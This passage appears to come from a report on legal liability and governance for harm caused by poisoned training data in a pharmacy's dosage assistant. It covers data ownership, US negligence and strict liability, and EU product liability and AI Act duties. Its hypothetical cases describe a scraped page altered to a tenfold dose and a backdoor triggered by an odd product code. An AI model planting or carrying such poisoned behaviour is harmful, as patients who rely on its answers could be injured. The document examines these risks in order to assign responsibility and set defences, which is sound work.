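An owner may have to approve data without the power to get it checked properly. Suppose the chief pharmacist asks for 30 hours of review a week to check 600 corrections, gets ten, and is told to keep the monthly release on schedule. If a false dose harms a patient, the approval record will name the chief pharmacist but not the manager who refused the other 20 hours. Naming an owner would then make the company's account of the failure less accurate. It could also make other staff less watchful, since the data is now someone else's job.

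The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models addresses a similar problem. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers who follow the code must define and allocate four separate responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The report relates these measures to good practice in other safety-critical industries. It interprets the code and recommends how to apply it, so it isn't evidence that the arrangement prevents accidents, and the code is meant for developers very different from the pharmacy company. But separating the responsibilities does answer part of the objection, because responsibility for a failure no longer falls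 on only one person.

The company could apply the same idea on a smaller scale. The chief pharmacist would be responsible for the corrections, the security team would support and monitor the work, an outside auditor would check it, and the board would oversee them all. A company with few staff can combine some of these jobs, but the person who approves data should never audit the approvals.

The owner also needs the power to reject data without a manager's consent, see all the records about it, spend an agreed sum on extra checks, and take a dispute to the board. In ten hours a week, the reviewers can check 200 corrections at three minutes each. The chief pharmacist must be able to keep the other 400 out of training, even if the product manager wants them. An executive who decides to include them anyway should accept the risk in writing.

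An auditor can test whether these powers are real by asking each owner when they last rejected data and what happened next. An owner who has never rejected any may have received only good data. It is more worrying if an owner rejected data that was used for training anyway, with no record of who overruled them. The company should then give the owner more authority or make the person who overrules them the owner.

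## Deciding who answers in law for harm from poisoned data

A named owner answers to the company's board for each source of data, but an injured patient can go to court. Suppose a vendor sells the company a collection of scraped pages about medicines. Somebody has altered a page about a rarely used medicine to give the maximum dose as 40 mg instead of 4 mg. The company trains its model on the page, the assistant repeats the false dose, and a pharmacist follows it. The patient survives with permanent injuries, for which a court would award $3 million.

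Whoever altered the page may have committed a crime, but nobody can find that person. The patient can still make claims against the vendor that supplied the data, the company that developed the assistant and the pharmacy that deployed it. The legal studies of poisoning discussed earlier cite no lawsuit over training data, so lawyers would have to argue largely by analogy.

### Duty of care

In the United States, the patient would probably sue for negligence, which means causing harm through a lack of proper care. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the only form of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. As Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, explains, the patient must show that each of these points is more likely true than not:

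- the defendant owed the patient a duty of care
- the defendant did not take reasonable care
- this failure caused the injury
- the injury is of a kind that the law compensates

Bodily injury clearly qualifies. The company's own bill for retraining is a purely economic loss, which courts usually leave to contracts.

Courts define the duty broadly, as an obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. The company sells an assistant that answers questions about doses, and the pharmacy hands medicines to patients, so neither could easily deny owing a duty. The vendor has a better chance of denying one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and the Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

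A vendor that sold general web text could argue that it resembles the publisher. The argument is weaker if the vendor knew that the pages would train a medicines assistant, and weaker still if it advertised them as checked. The website that hosted the altered page probably cannot be held liable if an outsider posted the text, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from most claims over their users' content. Choi doubts that the same law protects AI developers, because their systems generate the answers.

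### Reasonable care in figures

Reasonable care depends on what a careful person in the defendant's position would have done. Choi suggests that a court might expect an AI modeller to know as much as someone with a doctorate in machine learning, but expect a worker who cleans training data to know only as much as a high school or college graduate. For professionals such as doctors and pharmacists, the standard is usually the custom of the profession, so a court would probably ask whether pharmacists normally look up an unfamiliar dose before they dispense it.

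In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about an unattended barge, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers the probability of harm. The figures below are invented, with a loss of $3 million for each serious injury.

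| Precaution | Yearly cost (B) | Fall in the yearly chance of an injury (P) | Harm avoided (P × L) | Is leaving it out negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company compares the assistant's dose for every medicine with an approved reference | $12,000 | 1.5 percentage points | $45,000 | Yes |
| Company adds another backdoor scan before each release | $60,000 | 0.2 points | $6,000 | No |
| Vendor checks pages about doses before selling them to 20 developers | $30,000 | 0.2 points for each developer | $120,000 | Yes |
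| Pharmacy looks up the dose for 5,000 high-risk prescriptions | $10,000 | 1 point | $30,000 | Yes |

The vendor's $30,000 check protects the patients of all 20 customers, though it would not be worth the money for one customer alone. The company's dose comparison costs $12,000, so it pays for itself if it lowers the risk of a $3 million loss by more than 0.4 percentage points.

The probabilities are the weakest part of the calculation. The company could point to the small number of documented poisoning attacks and argue that its own risk was far below 0.4%. However, a dose comparison also catches honest mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the harm from those belongs in the calculation too. The company would therefore find it much harder to justify omitting a precaution that works against several causes of error than one that works only against sabotage.

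Jurors seldom see this formula. Under the standard California instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The company can still use the formula to decide beforehand which precautions it could defend leaving out.

### Causation when a stranger committed the crime

The patient must show that the company's particular lack of care caused the injury. Suppose the company never ran the dose comparison. If the assistant gave 40 mg whenever anyone asked about the medicine, the comparison would have exposed the error, so omitting it was a cause of the injury. If the false dose appeared only when a question included an odd product code, an ordinary comparison would have missed it, so omitting the comparison would have been careless but would not have caused the injury.

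Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, argues that the requirement to prove causation will defeat many claims because nobody can trace a harmful answer through a model's parameters. Ramakrishnan replies that judges often relax this requirement when a defendant was plainly careless. He cites *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which staff at a naval hospital had told a patient to take twice the recommended maximum of a drug, and she developed a fatal lung disease. Nobody could prove directly that the excess dose, rather than the drug itself, caused the disease. The Second Circuit held that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may infer that the negligence caused it.

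The defendants would also argue that the attacker caused the injury. A third party's act can break the chain of causation if it was too remote or unforeseeable, but a crime doesn't automatically do so. A landlord who leaves a building unlocked after a series of burglaries may be liable for the next one, because burglary is the danger a lock guards against. Choi notes that courts have sometimes found that a defendant should have foreseen hijackers.

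By 2026, a company that trains on web pages would struggle to argue that poisoning was unforeseeable, because NIST, OWASP and the NSA had all published warnings about it. The company need only have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the particular page or medicine involved. It could still argue that poisoning, though foreseeable, was too rare to justify an expensive precaution.

The publisher of the model that the company downloaded has a stronger defence. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that supplies a model to a university, which carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases. He argues that the developer should not be liable for a wrong diagnosis unless it had reason to expect the university to be careless. The false dose entered through the pharmacy company's own fine-tuning, so the model's publisher would be in much the same position as that developer.

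The patient may also receive less if the attacker is unknown, because some American states let a jury assign part of the blame to someone who isn't in court and make each defendant pay only its own share. If the jury assigned 60% to the attacker, 25% to the company and 15% to the pharmacy, the patient would get $1.2 million of the $3 million. In a state that makes a defendant also responsible for the share of a criminal it failed to guard against, the patient could collect the whole amount.

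### The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove carelessness. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares advanced AI to blasting and to keeping a tiger. American law calls such activities "abnormally dangerous", and people who engage in them must pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable precautions.

Under the legal test, courts consider whether an activity creates a highly significant risk despite reasonable care, and whether it is in common use. Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models is not common because it takes enormous computing power. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers, which would weaken that argument. He adds that courts have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous items rather than use them. The rule would be unlikely to apply to the pharmacy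 company in any case, since many businesses fine-tune models.

Weil also argues that negligence has a gap. A court can ask whether a developer left out a precaution, but some failures come from behaviour that nobody yet knows how to predict or prevent. A backdoor that no scan can find could harm a patient even if nobody in the chain was careless, and the patient would then bear the loss.

Ramakrishnan argues that the gap is narrower, because releasing a dangerous system can itself be negligent. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could similarly decide that nobody should sell a dosage assistant trained on millions of unread pages. But this argument covers only unreasonable releases. If the assistant's benefits justify a small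 risk that nobody could remove, the patient still gets no compensation.

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer pays for all the harm its model causes but earns only part of the value it creates. He gives the example of questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer must pay whenever someone uses an answer for self-harm, it has a reason to make the model refuse, even where answering would help far more people. Weil would rather subsidise the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy wouldn't change how a developer handles a particular kind of question, and that one precise enough to do so would be very hard to administer.

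He also argues that strict liability gives weak incentives when the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion can choose among three safety programmes to prevent a $200 billion catastrophe. The last two columns follow from his figures.

| Programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected loss, limited to $5 billion | Cost plus expected loss |
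|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic programme, which is the cheapest overall. Negligence improves on this if a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, because the developer then pays $50 million and owes no damages. But the comprehensive programme would cost another $150 million and prevent $800 million of expected harm, so reasonable care should require it. A developer that looked only at its own costs would still reject it, since the basic programme plus the risk of bankruptcy costs it only $60 million. On Ramakrishnan's figures, negligence therefore works better than strict liability, but neither is enough. He also argues that liability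 falls short because fear of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for evidence of danger, so he wants regulators to oversee testing before anyone comes to harm.

For clear failures, he proposes a compromise called the "behavioral malfunction doctrine". If a model plainly malfunctions, the patient could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it was careful. An answer of 40 mg for a medicine with a limit of 4 mg is a good candidate for the doctrine, but a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong is not.

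This compromise fits the pharmacy company's case better than either general rule. Ramakrishnan defends a negligence rule mainly because developers can't foresee every use of a general-purpose model, but a medicines assistant has one use, and a wrong dose is the obvious danger. The company also holds the training records, so it is much better placed than the patient to explain what went wrong.

### The European Union's new product liability rules

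In the EU, the patient will soon be able to bring a claim without proving carelessness. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for injuries that defective products cause. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product. In an earlier print of the same law, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the preamble confirms that this covers AI systems and software that customers use online.

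The preamble also states that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 2021, in a case about an Austrian newspaper that advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader was hurt, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

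The software itself is probably defective, because the company sells it to give correct answers about medicines and it gave a wrong one. The company might argue that a wrong dose is also just bad advice. That argument should work better for the vendor, whose scraped pages are more like the newspaper than like a program. But the directive also covers makers of defective components, and a component can be any "tangible or intangible" item integrated into a product. Nobody yet knows whether a court would treat pages that shaped a model's parameters as integrated into the model.

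| Party | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
| Data vendor | Uncertain: its pages may be information or a defective component |
| Company that trained the assistant | Liable as the manufacturer, including for defective components it built in |
| Pharmacy that only uses the assistant | Not liable under the directive, though national negligence law still applies |
| Pharmacy chain that sells the assistant under its own name | Liable as a manufacturer |
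| Publisher of a free model, outside any commercial activity | Not liable, but a company that builds the model into its product is |

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. This ability is important in the case of an assistant that the company keeps retraining on users' corrections.

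The attacker's anonymity matters much less than it does in the United States. Under Article 13, a court may not reduce the manufacturer's liability because a third party's act or omission also contributed to the damage. This applies to both the person who altered the page and the pharmacist who failed to look up the dose. A court may reduce the award only for the fault of the patient or of someone for whom the patient is responsible. But Article 13 applies only once the patient has proved that the product was defective, and a successful attack alone doesn't prove that.

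### Proof and defences under the directive

A patient who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, such as dataset histories, test results and reports of similar errors. The court must presume that the assistant was defective if the company doesn't comply, or if the patient shows an obvious malfunction in ordinary use or a breach of a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

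A company that never recorded where its data came from would have no such records to disclose, since the duty covers only evidence at its disposal. But the lack of records would help the patient argue that proof was excessively difficult, and it would leave the company with little evidence to rebut the presumption. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) adds that companies may have to organise technical evidence into a form the court can understand, instead of just handing over files.

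The company's best defence may be that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. This might succeed for a backdoor that no known method could find. It would fail for a false dose that a simple comparison would have exposed, even if the company never thought to make that comparison. The company generally can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the fault, because it remains responsible for software it can still update. A contract can't limit what the company owes the patient either, so the vendor's $40,000 cap described earlier would affect only how the two businesses divide the compensation between them.

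### When the directive starts to apply

The directive covers only products that first reach the EU market, or first go into use there, after December 8, 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed this date from December 9. Version 12 of the assistant was already in service in November, so it falls under the older rules, where it is less clear that software counts as a product. Later versions may be harder to classify, because an update that substantially modifies a product can bring it under the new law, but monthly retraining that the company planned from the start may not count as substantial.

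Each EU country also has to write the directive into national law by December 9. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken only initial steps, and there was no known public progress in the other five. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on December 4 that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament. In a country that misses the deadline, the patient would generally have to rely on existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

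National laws will differ in ways that could decide this case. According to Reed Smith, Finland excludes the defence based on the state of scientific knowledge, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering. Finland and Sweden have also proposed an easier test than "excessive difficulties" for patients who can't prove a defect, and this proposal may conflict with the directive. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that a business group has asked the European Commission for guidance on these presumptions.

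The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. Someone wrongly refused a loan by a poisoned credit model would have to rely on other laws. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with a member of the European Parliament. In October, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

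### Data duties in the EU AI Act

Articles 10 and 15 of the EU AI Act set requirements for high-risk AI systems. Article 10 covers the quality of training data. Providers, the act's term for developers, must manage how they collect, label and clean data, and must document its origin. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. A provider would therefore not automatically be in breach because its data contained one false page, but it probably would be if it had no way to look for such pages.

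Article 15 explicitly covers poisoning. It requires systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attacks on training data and pre-trained components. The word "unauthorised" could exclude some attackers, since a pharmacist who submits false corrections has permission to use the form, and the owner of a web page has permission to edit it. The sensible reading is that neither has permission to alter the model. The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly when it asked whether the IT manager had permission to do the damage. Otherwise, the article would not cover the easiest routes for attackers.

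AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, published a non-binding guide to the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The agency advises organisations to list the system's assets and the people connected with them, find the weaknesses, add controls and regularly check whether those controls work. It expects deployers to take measures too, within their own role, and warns against treating the guide's catalogue of threats as complete. The guide predates the 2026 amendment to the act, and the agency planned to revise it.

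According to the National Law Review, that amendment postponed both articles, like the other high-risk rules, to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in products. The later date would probably apply to the medicines assistant if it is legally a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Otherwise, it may not count as high-risk.

Once the articles apply, a breach of them could help the patient's claim under the Product Liability Directive, which presumes a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury. Until then, the patient would need to show a breach of another such requirement. If the assistant is a medical device, the EU's device rules already require developers to follow the state of the art in risk management and information security.

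### Unfair practices in US consumer law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, could act against the company without waiting for the patient to sue. It has long treated poor computer security as a potentially unfair business practice. Calo and colleagues argue that failing to anticipate and deal with the "tricking" of AI systems is just as unfair. They worry that if the law defines hacking as breaking in, companies may have little incentive to guard against attacks that don't need a break-in. They suggest that the FTC create a separate category for systems that can't withstand known attacks on machine learning, so that it could protect consumers without making every trick a crime.

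Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury. A patient can't inspect the company's training data, and a wrong dose can cause severe harm. The comparison with benefits resembles Hand's formula, so the FTC would have its strongest case if the company skipped a cheap check against a well-known attack.

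The argument faces obstacles. When Calo and colleagues wrote in 2018, the FTC's security cases had always involved exposed personal information, and a false dose exposes none. Later that year, the Eleventh Circuit threw out an FTC order against a medical laboratory, LabMD, because the order demanded a reasonable security programme without specifying what the laboratory had to do. An order about poisoning would therefore need precise requirements, such as comparing every dose with an approved reference before release. Even if the FTC won, the patient might get no money, and individuals can't sue under the FTC Act.

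### Security frameworks as evidence and as a shield

Published frameworks can help a court decide what reasonable care required. The patient's lawyer could show that NIST listed poisoning as a threat, that the NSA and its partners advised checking data before use, and that the company did neither of the checks its own policy required. Choi explains that good standards could help prove unreasonable conduct. Breaking a standard that a legislature or agency has made binding may count as negligence in itself.

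Compliance is persuasive evidence of care, but it isn't conclusive, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the tugs unseaworthy. If most developers trained models on unchecked medical pages, a court could likewise find that they all should have checked them.

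Choi thinks that while methods are changing fast, the customary practice of AI developers may be a better standard than a single idea of reasonable care. Experts would have to explain in court what developers do, and some practices would be obviously unacceptable. But custom seems a weak guide for poisoning, because developers disclose little about their training data, which makes the custom hard to establish. They also have an incentive to describe their own practices as normal.

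Frameworks can protect a company from liability when it can defend itself with a certificate instead of evidence that its system worked safely. The pharmacy company could pass an audit while the false dose remained in its data. Choi notes that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide, leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". A company could choose lenient thresholds and truthfully claim to have followed the framework.

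Some legislatures have strengthened the legal protection companies get from following a security framework. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. That may be fair compensation for the cost of following a mature framework against a familiar threat. A similar defence for data poisoning would be premature, because the frameworks' advice on training data still includes some measures that don't stop the attack. Following a framework protects a company much less under the Product Liability Directive, because liability doesn't depend on how careful the company was and following a voluntary framework is not in itself a defence.

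The executive's written acceptance of the backdoor risk could also hurt the company, because it would prove that the company knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan warns that such records can expose a company to punitive damages, which may tempt it to test less and write less down. Courts can reduce that temptation by giving real credit to a company that tested honestly and acted on the results. The useful evidence is therefore specific to the injury: whether the company had a control against false doses, how many planted errors that control caught, and what staff did about the ones it missed.
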